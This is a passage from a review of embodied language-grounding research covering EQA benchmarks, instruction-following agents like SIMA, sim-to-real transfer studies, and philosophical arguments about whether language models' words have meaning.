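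| The answer is a matter of taste | Whether a painting is beautiful | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| All questions | | 22.2% | 42.8% | 91.2% |

Of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at declining questions it should not answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the worst, declining only 1.0% of them. A system that refused every question would score 100%, so the score means little unless the system also answers ordinary questions well. AbstainEQA includes both kinds of question for this reason.

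Gemini did best on questions whose wording alone shows that they can't be answered, such as who put a vase in a room, which a photograph of the vase won't show. A question about "the white cabinet" sounds normal, and only someone who has kept track of the whole tour knows that there are several. No model recognised more than 11% of such questions as ambiguous. In EQA v1, the *unique* operation removed every question of this kind, so the benchmark never tested whether an agent noticed that "the white cabinet" could refer to several objects. Noticing this is part of grounding the phrase, and 2025 models that could recognise white cabinets mostly did not do it.

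The pattern isn't perfect. The models also missed most questions of taste, which can be recognized from their wording too, and people were least consistent on these questions. Wu, Zhou and colleagues report that larger models, different prompts and more reasoning brought only small improvements, and that models given extra training on the task learned to rely on cues in the text.

### EmbodiedBrain and the scores of late 2026

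*EmbodiedBrain* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gives the model more control over its own memory and movement. At each step, the model sees a first-person view and several overhead pictures of its surroundings that the software draws from depth-camera data. It can write notes on its progress, label places on the map, and save or delete images. To move, it points at a spot on one of the pictures, and a separate planner works out the path. The developers did not train the model further for any of the tasks.

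The table compares EmbodiedBrain with earlier systems. MemoryEQA and 3D-Mem also store what the agent has seen, and QwenNav-8B is a navigation model that here carries out a larger model's plans. MT-HM3D is a set of multiple-choice questions that require comparing several objects. The OpenEQA column gives results for the setting in which the agent explores, usually on a subset of 184 questions.

| System | HM-EQA | MT-HM3D | EXPRESS-Bench, answer only | OpenEQA, exploring |
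|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Mem | 50.4 | n/a | n/a | 52.6 |
| MemoryEQA | 61.4 or 63.4 | 43.1 or 55.1 | n/a | 36.8 (all 557) |
| FAST-EQA | 69.2 | 50.5 | 68.7 | 49.0 |
| QwenNav-8B | 74.1 | 52.1 | 77.7 | n/a |
| EmbodiedBrain | 77.6 | 53.8 | 78.8 | n/a |

MemoryEQA has two scores on each multiple-choice set because Du and colleagues list lower figures than Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues do. On MT-HM3D, EmbodiedBrain is ahead of MemoryEQA's lower score and slightly behind its higher one.

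Neither group reports a blind score for either multiple-choice set, so it is hard to tell how much of the 77.6% on HM-EQA an agent could get from the question and choices alone. On EXPRESS-Bench, the main scores reported for the newer systems leave out the grounding score that distinguishes the benchmark. EmbodiedBrain's 78.8 is 25 points above the score of the blind Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but EmbodiedBrain uses a different model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which might guess better or worse.

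In OpenEQA's exploring setting, MemoryEQA scores 36.8, barely above blind GPT-4's 35.5. The best score in the table, 52.6, is far below the 76.8 that Gemini 3 Flash reached from recorded tours. Part of that gap comes from exploration and part from older answering models, such as the GPT-4o that FAST-EQA uses. Wizwand's leaderboard *Active Question Answering on OpenEQA v1 (HM3D)* lists 74 for R4, a system that looks up what it has seen by place and time, but it doesn't describe the test in enough detail to compare that score with the others.

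Du and colleagues' other experiments are better evidence of what such benchmarks now measure. They gave Qwen3.8-27B household tasks in AI2-THOR and ProcTHOR, using either the benchmark's standard interface or EmbodiedBrain. With EmbodiedBrain, success rose from 9.3% to 86.1% in AI2-THOR and from 2.4% to 64.6% in ProcTHOR. The model's vocabulary was the same both times, so its low scores with the standard interface were a poor measure of that vocabulary. EmbodiedBrain includes another model that suggests objects relevant to the task, which may help with linking words to things. But when the researchers removed both those suggestions and the model's own place marks, success in ProcTHOR was still 52.8%.

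How the agent moved mattered more. The model succeeded on only 22.8% of the ProcTHOR tasks when it had to choose from a fixed list of movement commands instead of pointing at a destination. Without the overhead map, it succeeded on 48.0%. Removing the saved images from memory made a smaller difference to question answering, lowering HM-EQA accuracy from 77.6% to 73.8%.

A stronger model needs less of this help. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 76.8% in AI2-THOR and 57.5% in ProcTHOR with the standard interface. Li and colleagues also cite two recent evaluations in which GPT-6 Astra, acting as a robot controller, showed substantial ability at manipulation and navigation in the settings tested but had limited precision and dynamic control.

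Agents can still succeed at answering without succeeding at acting, and vice versa. *Embodied-BenchForge* includes tasks in which the agent must do something and then answer questions about the episode. Several small models answered moderately well but almost never completed the task, much like the agent in Garg and colleagues' audit. Gemini 3 Flash completed 72% of the tasks, answered 60% of the questions correctly, and did both in 43% of cases, which is the rate one would expect if the two were independent.

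Du and colleagues also examined 160 failures of EmbodiedBrain with Qwen3.8-27B, 40 from each of four kinds of task. The most common cause was picking the wrong target, instance or reference, in 39% of cases, followed by poor search or planning, in 36%. Wrong targets caused 65% of the failures to find a named object. Pretraining has therefore not removed the problem that the 2017 tests set out to study, since an agent that knows what "chair" means in general can still pick the wrong object in a particular house.

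## Do results from templates and simulators carry over to human instructions and real rooms?

Early agents learned from program-generated sentences in simulated rooms. A robot in someone's home would have to handle both that person's own wording and a physical building. Researchers have mostly studied these two changes separately, which makes it easier to tell whether a lower score comes from the language or from what the agent sees and how it moves.

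### How people write directions

Every instruction in the Doom room begins "Go to the", and Das and colleagues' 4,246 training questions use only 147 different sentences. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, collected directions from people instead. They set their dataset, Room-to-Room, in the 90 scanned buildings of Matterport3D and built it in three steps:

1. They took the points where the scanning camera had stood, on average 2.25 metres apart, and linked neighbouring points wherever a robot could move between them.
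2. A program picked a start and a goal, usually in different rooms, and found the shortest route. The researchers kept routes of at least five metres with four to six links, which left 7,189 routes, about ten metres long on average.
3. For each route, three paid online workers looked at it in a 3D viewer and wrote directions that would let "a smart robot" find the goal.

The 21,567 instructions average 29 words and use about 3,100 different words in total. On one route, from a pool into a house with a bar, one worker told the robot to "wait by the wine bottles that have grapes by them", another to stop "when you reach the 2 entry ways", and a third to stop "on the circle on the ground". An agent that follows all three has to recognise the same spot from different landmarks.

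The agent succeeds if it chooses to stop within three metres of the goal. In test buildings the agent had not seen in training, people succeeded 86.4% of the time and the agent 20.4%. An agent that picked a random direction and moved forward five times succeeded 13.2% of the time, partly because every route has four to six links.

The agent had trained on human directions, so its low score does not show that it failed to transfer from templates to human wording. It did almost twice as well in its training buildings as in new ones, and wording can't explain much of that gap because the directions for both came from the same pool of workers. Anderson, Wu and colleagues suggest that the links it had learned between words and images were specific to the training buildings.

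*Room-Across-Room* (2020), a successor to *Room-to-Room*, has 126,000 spoken instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. Its 16,500 routes are meant to counter known biases in that dataset. It also records each speaker's position and direction of view over time, so researchers can match a phrase to the view it describes.

### Training on templates, testing on human wording

Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, changed only the wording. They trained agents on templates in a simulated room, then tested them in the same room on instructions that people had typed. There were two tasks:

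- In the find task, the room held two objects, and the agent had to lift the one in an instruction such as "Find a pillow". The templates covered 80 kinds of object. Lifting one at random would succeed 50% of the time.
- In the put task, the room held three small objects, a bed and a tray, and the instruction was of the form "Put a mug on the tray". Putting a random object in a random place would succeed 17% of the time.

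For the find task, 40 people entered a room with a single object and typed what they found there. For the put task, people saw a red object and a white bed or tray, and had to ask somebody to put one on the other without mentioning the colours. The templates for the put task contained 19 different words, and people used 180. For "Put a train on the bed", one person typed "Put the tractor on the bed" and another "Place a toyvehicle on the bed".

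The researchers compared agents that learned language only from the templates with agents that used BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. They left BERT unchanged during training so that it would not adapt to the template sentences. Some agents also trained with *typo noise*, which replaced about 1% of the characters in the templates with characters from neighbouring keys. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes.

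| Agent | Find: templates | Find: synonyms | Find: human wording | Put: templates | Put: both nouns replaced by synonyms | Put: human wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 89 | 57 | 66 | 98 | 10 | 42 |
| No pretraining, typo noise | 86 | 64 | 69 | 97 | 13 | 56 |
| BERT | 93 | 77 | 76 | 99 | 57 | 49 |
| BERT, extra trained layer, typo noise | 89 | 74 | 73 | 98 | 70 | 70 |
| People | n/a | n/a | 75 | n/a | n/a | 69 |

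Without pretraining, success in the put task fell from 98% on templates to 42% on human wording. The room, the objects and the required movements were the same, so the drop comes from the language. Nothing in the agent's training connected "cup" with "mug", and it did worse than random putting when synonyms replaced both nouns, as in "Put a cup on the box" for a mug and a tray.

BERT supplied many of those connections, but alone it raised the score on human instructions only to 49%. The best agent added typo noise and a trained layer that relates each word to parts of the image, and reached 70%, half of the way from 42% to 98%. Typo noise alone took the agent without pretraining to 56%, so pretraining accounts for roughly half of the 28-point gain. Typo noise also improved the scores on synonyms, which contain no typos. Hill and colleagues think it keeps the agent from fitting the template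 sentences too closely.

The best agents did about as well as people who had not written the instructions. People failed mostly when an instruction was unclear, such as a request to put "a toy" on the bed when any of the objects could be a toy. Unclear instructions probably cause many of the agents' remaining failures too, although the human scores are rough because they come from only five testers and a few episodes.

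The test covers few of the requests people might make. Every instruction in the put task calls for the same action, so an agent could succeed without distinguishing "put", "move" and "keep". The result is good evidence that a pretrained encoder helps with unfamiliar nouns, but weak evidence about verbs.

### SIMA and people's instructions in many games

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes SIMA, an agent trained without templates. SIMA sees the screen of a video game and produces key presses and mouse movements, as a human player would. It learned by copying recordings of people in more than ten environments, including the planet-exploration game No Man's Sky and several simulated rooms and houses built for research. In some recordings, one player told another what to do, while in others a player played freely and described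 the actions afterwards. Most instructions take less than about ten seconds to carry out.

A commercial game doesn't record whether a player has followed an arbitrary instruction, so the researchers judged success in three ways:

- In research environments, a program checked the positions and states of the objects.
- In games with a lot of on-screen text, a program looked for the message that appears when a player completes the task, such as collecting wood.
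- For other tasks, typically five people who had played the game for at least 16 hours watched a video of each attempt. They marked it as a failure if the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task.

On a selection of tasks in No Man's Sky, SIMA succeeded 34% of the time and experienced players 60%. Some players failed because they opened a menu they did not need. An agent trained without instructions succeeded 11% of the time. A scene can give away the task, since an agent that sees a knife, a carrot and a cutting board may cut the carrot whatever the instruction. SIMA's 23-point lead over the agent trained without instructions is good evidence that it used the words.

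Abi Raad and colleagues also trained agents on all but one environment and tested them on the one left out. These agents nearly always beat the agent without language. They could follow general instructions such as "go down the hill" in a new game, but could not do things specific to that game. The vision component had already processed video from some of the held-out games, but not from Goat Simulator 3, where the agent still did about as well as one trained only on that game.

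SIMA's language component learned its vocabulary from the recordings alone. The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a successor built on Gemini, Google's pretrained model, and further trained on recordings of play and then by reward. When asked to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 went to the red one. It also followed instructions in French and Mandarin, although it had been trained to act only in English. The team reports these as examples, without success rates.

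SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks across the training games, compared with 31% for SIMA and 71% for people. SIMA's 31% is not comparable with its earlier 34% because, according to Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (2025), the new tasks are much harder. Many now require the on-screen message to stay up for several seconds, and in some the agent fails if it keeps acting after it has finished. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and people did better when the researchers removed the time limits.

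SIMA 2 also did better than SIMA in games it had never played. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA managed two and SIMA 2 managed 26. Gemini's training data probably included a lot about Minecraft, so ASKA, a Viking game first released in 2024, is a stricter test of performance in new surroundings. SIMA 2 beat SIMA there by more than 10 points. Complete beginners succeeded on about 32% of sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks, so low scores in a new game are normal for people too.

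Without the extra training, the small Gemini model that SIMA 2 is based on completed 3.2% of the automatically judged tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Vocabulary can't be the main problem, because these models can already interpret words like "campfire". The SIMA Team concludes that the ability to act has to come from training. That may be true of controlling a game with a keyboard and mouse, but Du and colleagues' EmbodiedBrain greatly improved a model's success on household tasks without further training.

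SIMA 2's remaining failures also seem to come more from control and search than from language. It struggled with hunting and fighting, which need quick, precise movements, and it often explored badly. Google DeepMind hopes to transfer the agent's skills to robots. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the games researcher Julian Togelius was open to the idea but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games".

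### What changes when an agent leaves the simulator

*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) divides the sim-to-real gap, the difference in performance between a simulator and the physical world, into a part that concerns perception and a part that concerns movement. For an agent that follows instructions indoors, the main differences are these:

- **Images.** A robot's camera is often worse than the one that scanned the training buildings, and it loses detail in bright and dark areas. Glass walls reflect, and the light changes during the day.
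- **Position.** A simulator can tell the agent exactly where it is. One small robot that estimated its position from its wheels and motion sensors was wrong by about 40 centimetres on average. A laser scanner cut the error to about 7.
- **Movement.** In many simulators, "forward 25 centimetres" moves the agent exactly that far. A robot's wheels slip, so the same commands can end in different places.
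- **Layout.** A Room-to-Room agent jumps from one camera point to the next, and the simulator lists the points it can reach. A building supplies no such list. Its rooms may also be messier than the scanned ones, which were mostly tidy, often luxurious and almost empty of people.

None of these differences changes the meaning of the instruction, but any of them can make an agent that understood it fail.

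### Does the better agent in the simulator also win on the robot?

Simulators could still be useful for comparing agents if the agents that do better in the simulator also do better on a robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested this in a lab room of 6.5 by 10 metres with cardboard boxes as obstacles. They scanned the room and loaded the scan into Habitat. Nine agents then attempted the same 15 routes, three times each, in the simulated room and on a robot in the real one. The task involved no language, because each agent received the distance and direction of its goal.

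They measured the success rate and *SPL*, which stands for success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i × l_i / max(p_i, l_i)

Here N is the number of episodes, S_i is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, l_i is the length of the shortest route, and p_i is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that takes a 10-metre route to its goal when the shortest is 8 metres scores 0.8 for that episode.

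The researchers then calculated the correlation between simulated and real scores. A value near 1 means that agents that score higher in the simulator also score higher on the robot, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores don't help predict real ones. For success, the correlation was only 0.18. Nearly every agent reached its goal almost every time in the simulator, but results on the robot varied widely. For SPL, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in the opposite order on the robot.

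Much of the trouble came from collisions. In Habitat, an agent that walked into a wall slid along it, while the robot stopped on contact. Some agents had learned to use sliding to cut corners, and their routes came out shorter than the shortest possible route. When the researchers turned sliding off in the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for SPL, and only 5 pairs changed places. The SPL of two of the nine agents shows the effect:

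| Agent | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that used a depth camera | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| One that used a colour camera | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

With sliding, the simulator picked the wrong agent. Without it, the simulated scores were within 0.02 of the real ones.

The improved correlation would probably be lower in other buildings, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best match for these nine agents in this room. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) also notes that the room was simple, with large boxes, an even floor and no doors.

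The problem probably affects other tests too, since DeepMind Lab and AI2-THOR also let agents slide, though House3D did not. Sliding matters less in Hermann and colleagues' small rooms, where the agent chose between two objects in plain view, than in a house full of doorways.

### Following written directions on a robot

Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, put an agent trained on Room-to-Room onto a small wheeled robot. They tested it in a 325-square-metre office it had never seen, and in a scanned copy of that office. Online workers wrote 111 directions for the office, averaging 25 words, following the same procedure as for Room-to-Room.

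To replace the simulator's list of reachable points, the researchers trained a separate network that used the robot's laser scanner and camera to suggest up to five nearby places to go. The agent chose among them, and standard robot software planned the path and avoided obstacles. To prepare the agent for a different camera, the researchers randomly varied the brightness and colours of its training images.

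| Who followed the directions | Success |
|---|---|
| People, in the scanned copy | 93% |
| Agent, in the scanned copy | 55.9% |
| Robot, with a map and a network of points prepared in advance | 46.8% |
| Robot, with no preparation | 22.5% |

The directions were the same throughout, so their wording can't explain the fall from 55.9% to 22.5%. Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute 3.9 points of the fall to the different camera images and 5.2 points to the robot's slightly different viewpoints. These losses amount to about four and six of the 111 directions, so the split is uncertain. The largest loss, 24 points, came when the robot relied on the network that suggested places to go.

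In one case, the route ran between two bookshelves, and the network proposed no points in the narrow gap. Even an agent that understood "between the bookshelves" perfectly would have failed, because it could choose only from the proposed points. The score alone doesn't distinguish this failure from a misunderstanding.

The agent was also 37 points behind people in the simulator. That gap may include failures of language as well as vision, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The gap is slightly overstated, because the researchers collected four sets of directions for each route and discarded the one that people found hardest to follow.

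The robot's agent had trained on human directions, so that experiment did not test the change from templates to human wording. Hill and colleagues tested that change but left open whether their method would work on a robot. These two experiments therefore can't show how much an agent's performance would drop if it faced both changes at once.

### Finding objects in real homes

A one-word goal leaves little room for misunderstanding, so a task that uses one isolates vision and control better. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, sent robots to find named types of object in six homes, with no maps or earlier visits. An end-to-end network, which turns images directly into movements, succeeded 77% of the time in simulation but only 23% in the homes. A modular system, which has separate parts for tasks such as recognising objects and deciding where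 to go, succeeded 90% of the time in the homes.

Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end network's drop in performance to the difference between simulated and real images. In a modular system, the part that decides where to go can work from a map, so a change in lighting mainly affects the part that recognises objects, which researchers can train on real photographs. Given the same word in the same homes, the end-to-end network succeeded 23% of the time and the modular system 90%, which is strong evidence that the network's failures were not failures of language.

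They also found that agents fail for different reasons in simulation and in real homes, so fixing the most common failure in the simulator may not improve the robot's performance there.

Work in 2026 has reduced some of these losses. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) uses an agent trained without the network of camera points or all-round images, so it avoids the step that reduced the 2020 robot's performance most. The robot steers like a car. In real buildings, its SPL was about 19% lower than in simulation, and a measure of how closely it followed the described route was about 12% lower. The researchers attribute these drops to sensor noise, lighting and changes in the surroundings. The agent had some extra training on real data, so these figures measure the gap that remained after adaptation.

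*SysNav* (2026) describes a modular system, run on wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots, in which a vision-language model reasons over a map of rooms and objects. In one episode, the system had to find an object "near" another and checked the positions of a microwave and a refrigerator before accepting the target. The researchers ran 78 real-world episodes, 4 of them in building-scale environments, as a qualitative evaluation, so they are better evidence of what the system can do than of how often it succeeds.

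Simple object handling can also carry over, as it did when Pikus and colleagues trained a small model in simulation and then ran it on physical robots.

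## Could an agent pass these tests and still not understand language?

Even if an agent reached the named object every time and answered every question correctly, in simulated houses and in real ones, researchers would still disagree about what it had learned. One objection is that the tests use only a small part of the language. Another is that fetching things on command is the wrong kind of evidence. There is also doubt about whether an agent needs to pass such tests to understand language, because language models trained on text use the word "torch" competently without ever having had to find one.

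### Words that a room cannot show

The tests cover the names of visible things, colours, sizes, places and a few actions such as lifting and putting. Even "not" caused trouble for agents that had mastered all of these, and ordinary conversation is full of harder cases:

| Expression | What the listener has to grasp | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the other cup, because this one leaks" | The leak is the reason, so a third cup that leaks won't do either | A choice that only the reason settles |
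| "I promise to water the plants" | Others can now blame the speaker if the plants die | A second person, and a later chance to keep or break the promise |
| "Put it back where it was yesterday" | The speaker is counting back from today | Memory that lasts from one day to the next |
| "Lovely weather", said in a storm | The speaker means the opposite | A speaker whose attitude the agent can work out |
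| "It's cold in here", said beside an open window | The speaker wants someone to shut the window | Credit for an action that nobody named |

A designer could build some of these tests now. Testing "yesterday" requires little more than a clock and longer episodes, but "promise" is harder to test because using it correctly depends on what people expect of one another, which doesn't appear in any image.

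*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) uses an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which someone has written "BULL" on the fence of a large field. A reader infers that a dangerous animal is nearby, on the other side of the fence. An agent could learn to walk to every bull in a simulator and still not understand that the sign is a warning to keep away.

Defenders of the tests can reply that concrete words come first and other words build on them, as Harnad's "zebra" builds on "horse" and "stripes". Bisk and colleagues support this with metaphors such as "a distant concern", which rely on the fact that faraway things have little effect here. That is plausible, but no agent in these experiments had to use what it learned about distance in a house to understand "a distant concern".

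*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, suggests that the meaning of words like "and" and "therefore" may lie entirely in their relations to other words. If so, a large body of text could teach these words better than any simulated environment.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

The best-known argument that text alone is not enough comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They call the observable side of language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth, its *form*. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

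M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of *communicative intents*, the purposes for which people use them. A listener understands an expression by working out the intent from its conventional meaning and the situation. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the intent is for them to pose with a hand inside their coat flap, which is not part of the conventional meaning of "Napoleon".

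A model that learns only by predicting text has nothing that links the text to what people use it to communicate, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn meaning however much text it gets. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the two. It handles small talk well, and when the other person describes a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", but it couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful answer.

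Picking out the coconut is a go-to-object task without the navigation. In another of their examples, a model trained on text and on photographs unconnected to that text must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping, which is close to EQA. Their argument therefore favours grounded tests, which require the link that a text-only learner lacks.

Bender and Koller's definition also limits what a perfect score could prove. In the Doom room, a program draws "Go to the green torch" from a list, so there is no speaker who wants the torch. The agent learns which object fits the sentence, which is part of the sentence's conventional meaning, but it never has to work out what a speaker intends. Bender and Koller also cite studies in which toddlers learned a label from someone attending to the same object, but not from a speaker hidden behind a screen. The Doom agents learned colour and object words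 from reward without such a partner, so shared attention is not necessary for grounding in the narrow sense.

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice in such cases. This doesn't clearly refute the prediction, because developers also train chatbots on people's ratings and often on images, and Bender and Koller allow that such extra signals can teach some meaning.

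They also considered what would follow if models trained only on text in each language came to translate as accurately as models trained on translations. They answered that accurate translation might not require understanding. This protects the thesis, but if every success can count as evidence that the task did not need meaning, no behavioural test could settle the matter. A critic could dismiss a perfect score in the Doom room in the same way.

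### A middle stage on the way to conversation

Bisk and colleagues accept that text is not enough but do not think a simulated house is enough either. They sort language learners into five *World Scopes*, according to what the learner can draw on:

| World Scope | What the learner draws on | Condition for belonging to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | Small, carefully prepared collections of text | None given |
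| 2. Internet | Text from the whole web | None given |
| 3. Perception | Sights and sounds as well | The learner cannot succeed without perceiving |
| 4. Embodiment | The results of its own actions as well | Nobody could list all its possible actions and their consequences |
| 5. Social | Dealings with people as well | It needs a person's cooperation to reach its goals |

The Doom task meets the condition for perception, since an agent without images did no better than guessing. EQA v1 largely fails it, because a system given only the question beat most of the agents. Neither task meets the condition for embodiment. The Doom agent has three actions, and Bisk and colleagues say that even complex simulators have a set of actions that researchers can list. So an agent could perform perfectly on these tasks and reach only the middle of the scale, without having shown physical control or social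 use of language.

"Experience Grounds Language" makes social use the highest of its five levels of experience because people use words to affect one another. A child learns the effect of "You're so lame!" by saying it and watching the reaction. "Don't be a fool!" may be playful to one person and hurtful to another who once struggled at school. A go-to-object task has no listener with feelings or a history, so an agent could pass it without learning how words affect people.

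The condition for embodiment is questionable. It would exclude a capable robot whose controller chooses from a fixed list of movements, although the length of the list has little bearing on what the robot's words mean. The order of the stages also looks less certain than it did in 2020. Bisk and colleagues expected that a learner with video but no body would probably fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it had never thrown one. Language models now answer such questions easily and hold conversations without having been embodied first. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

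### How much a model learns from text alone

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) measured how far a text-only model is from linking words to what they refer to. In their colour test, they gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired a colour's name with its amounts of red, green and blue, such as "orange" with [255, 165, 0]. All the examples came from one part of the colour range, and the model then had to name colours from another part.

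*Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that the model's three most likely answers included the right name 34% of the time, against 13% by chance. The marking was strict, so "wine" counted as wrong if the listed name was "dark red".

Web pages often list colour codes with their names, so the model could have memorised the pairs. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the colours, giving each code a different name while keeping the relations between colours the same. In a similar test of directions, they drew small grids out of text characters and asked where a symbol was, for example on the left or in the north. The largest model, GPT-3, could name directions it had not seen in the examples, even in rotated grids, but smaller models could not.

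This is good evidence that GPT-3 had already learned from text how direction words relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to connect the whole set to a grid. Hermann and colleagues' agent, which started out knowing no words, needed far more practice. But the colour codes and grids were typed text, so GPT-3 never had to find an orange object in a picture, which even a weak Doom agent has to attempt.

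Other work suggests that the step from text to pictures is also smaller than Bender and Koller's example of the jumping dogs implies. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a 2023 study in which Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. A linear mapping could translate between the two sets of representations, and the larger models matched better. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that merely asking a text-only model to "see" or "hear" moves its representations closer to those of models trained on images or sound. Bender and Koller are right that text and unconnected photographs do not link themselves, because someone still has to supply the mapping, but the amount left to learn is small.

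### Do a language model's words refer to anything?

A matching structure does not settle what the words are about, since a street plan of one town might happen to fit another. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore separate *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for, from links between one representation and another. A model that ties the word "dog" to pictures of dogs has only linked two representations, and the question of how either one is about dogs remains. They set two conditions for reference:

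1. The internal state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any and rely on what others have said or written. Text gives a language model the same sort of indirect link.
2. Training or evolution has kept the state because carrying that information led to success. This condition makes mistakes possible, because a state whose job is to track dogs can get dogs wrong.

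Predicting the next word does not clearly meet the second condition, since success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human ratings does meet it, because raters reward true answers and truth depends on the world. On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. An agent that learned the names of new objects in a 3D room, and was rewarded for picking up the right one, has grounded words, at least relative to its virtual world. SayCan, a 2022 robot system, uses a language model to break requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model, so its body adds nothing to what the model's words mean.

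FAST-EQA and EmbodiedBrain also use pretrained models without further training in the test houses. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, any reference the models' words have was there before the first episode, and exploring a house adds none. An agent from 2017 that learned "torch" by reward would owe its grounding to the simulated room, while a far better pretrained agent from 2026 would not. We therefore cannot tell from the scores which agent's words became grounded through acting. When the two philosophers returned to *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2026, they singled out newer models that learn to turn images and instructions into robot movements, because training these models does connect perception, action and success.

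Their critics mostly dispute whether a link to the world inherited from human authors counts as grounding. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that language models get round Harnad's problem without solving it, because human authors have already connected the words to the world through perception, action and social life. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the philosophers' 2026 post, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller until those states guide successful behaviour. The objection applies equally to the Doom agent. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of it, because they claim only that such states can be about something and say explicitly that this does not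 amount to understanding.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes the middle position that language models may inherit a derivative form of reference from human language without referring as people do. Rhee also points out that we never inspect the link between another person's word and its object. We judge that someone is talking about Paris because they can tell it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections, explain how it relates to other things and pick up the subject again later. A go-to-object episode tests only the first of these abilities, telling the right object from the wrong ones.

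A more radical reply drops reference as the foundation. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although nobody can point to either. But Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that in the philosopher Ned Block's original version of this theory, the roles connect what a system senses to what it does, and a text-only model doesn't straightforwardly sense or act. An embodied agent does both, so even a theory that makes reference secondary gives some reason to care about acting.

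Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, traced how models use information about the surroundings to predict a word. They found that components in the middle layers gather this information and pass it to the prediction, although nobody had trained the models to ground words. This shows that the models use a link between words and surroundings, but it does not show whether an inherited link is enough for meaning.

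### Necessary but not sufficient?

Passing these tests isn't necessary for understanding language, because an agent can fail them for other reasons. A blind person would fail the Doom task, which presents the room only as images, but would still understand "Go to the green torch." Poor control can also cause failure. Du and colleagues' model succeeded at far more household tasks when it used EmbodiedBrain's better controls, though it had learned no new words.

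Failing these tests can still be evidence that an agent does not understand language. If an agent can see the objects and steer to any of them, but goes to the red torch when told to go to the green one, it very probably does not understand "green". Researchers therefore have to measure seeing and steering separately. Suppose an agent reaches 95% of targets marked with an arrow but only 60% of targets that it has to find by name. Steering cannot explain the 35-point gap. Asking the agent to name the objects in view would help to show whether it fails to recognise them or fails to use the instruction.

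An agent may also succeed by a shortcut, without understanding the instruction. A perfect score is stronger evidence of understanding when the shortcut would have scored worse. An agent that ignores "tall" would still reach the tall green torch in about 88% of episodes with randomly chosen objects, so its chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.88²⁰, or about 8%. If every room also contained a short green torch, the same agent would be right half the time, and its chance would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. More episodes help only if the shortcut fails in some of them. More trials on the training tasks, however many, would not have exposed the robot models that matched each cube to the plate of its own colour.

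Many shortcuts fail on held-out combinations, but Hill and colleagues raise a remaining objection to their own results. They write that their agent "in no way exhibits complete systematicity", and that its generalisation can always be described as *interpolation*. Millière and Buckner define this as handling cases similar enough to the training examples, as opposed to extrapolating to cases with little or no support in training. Hill and colleagues decline to argue the philosophical point and answer only that their test instructions differed in category from the training ones.

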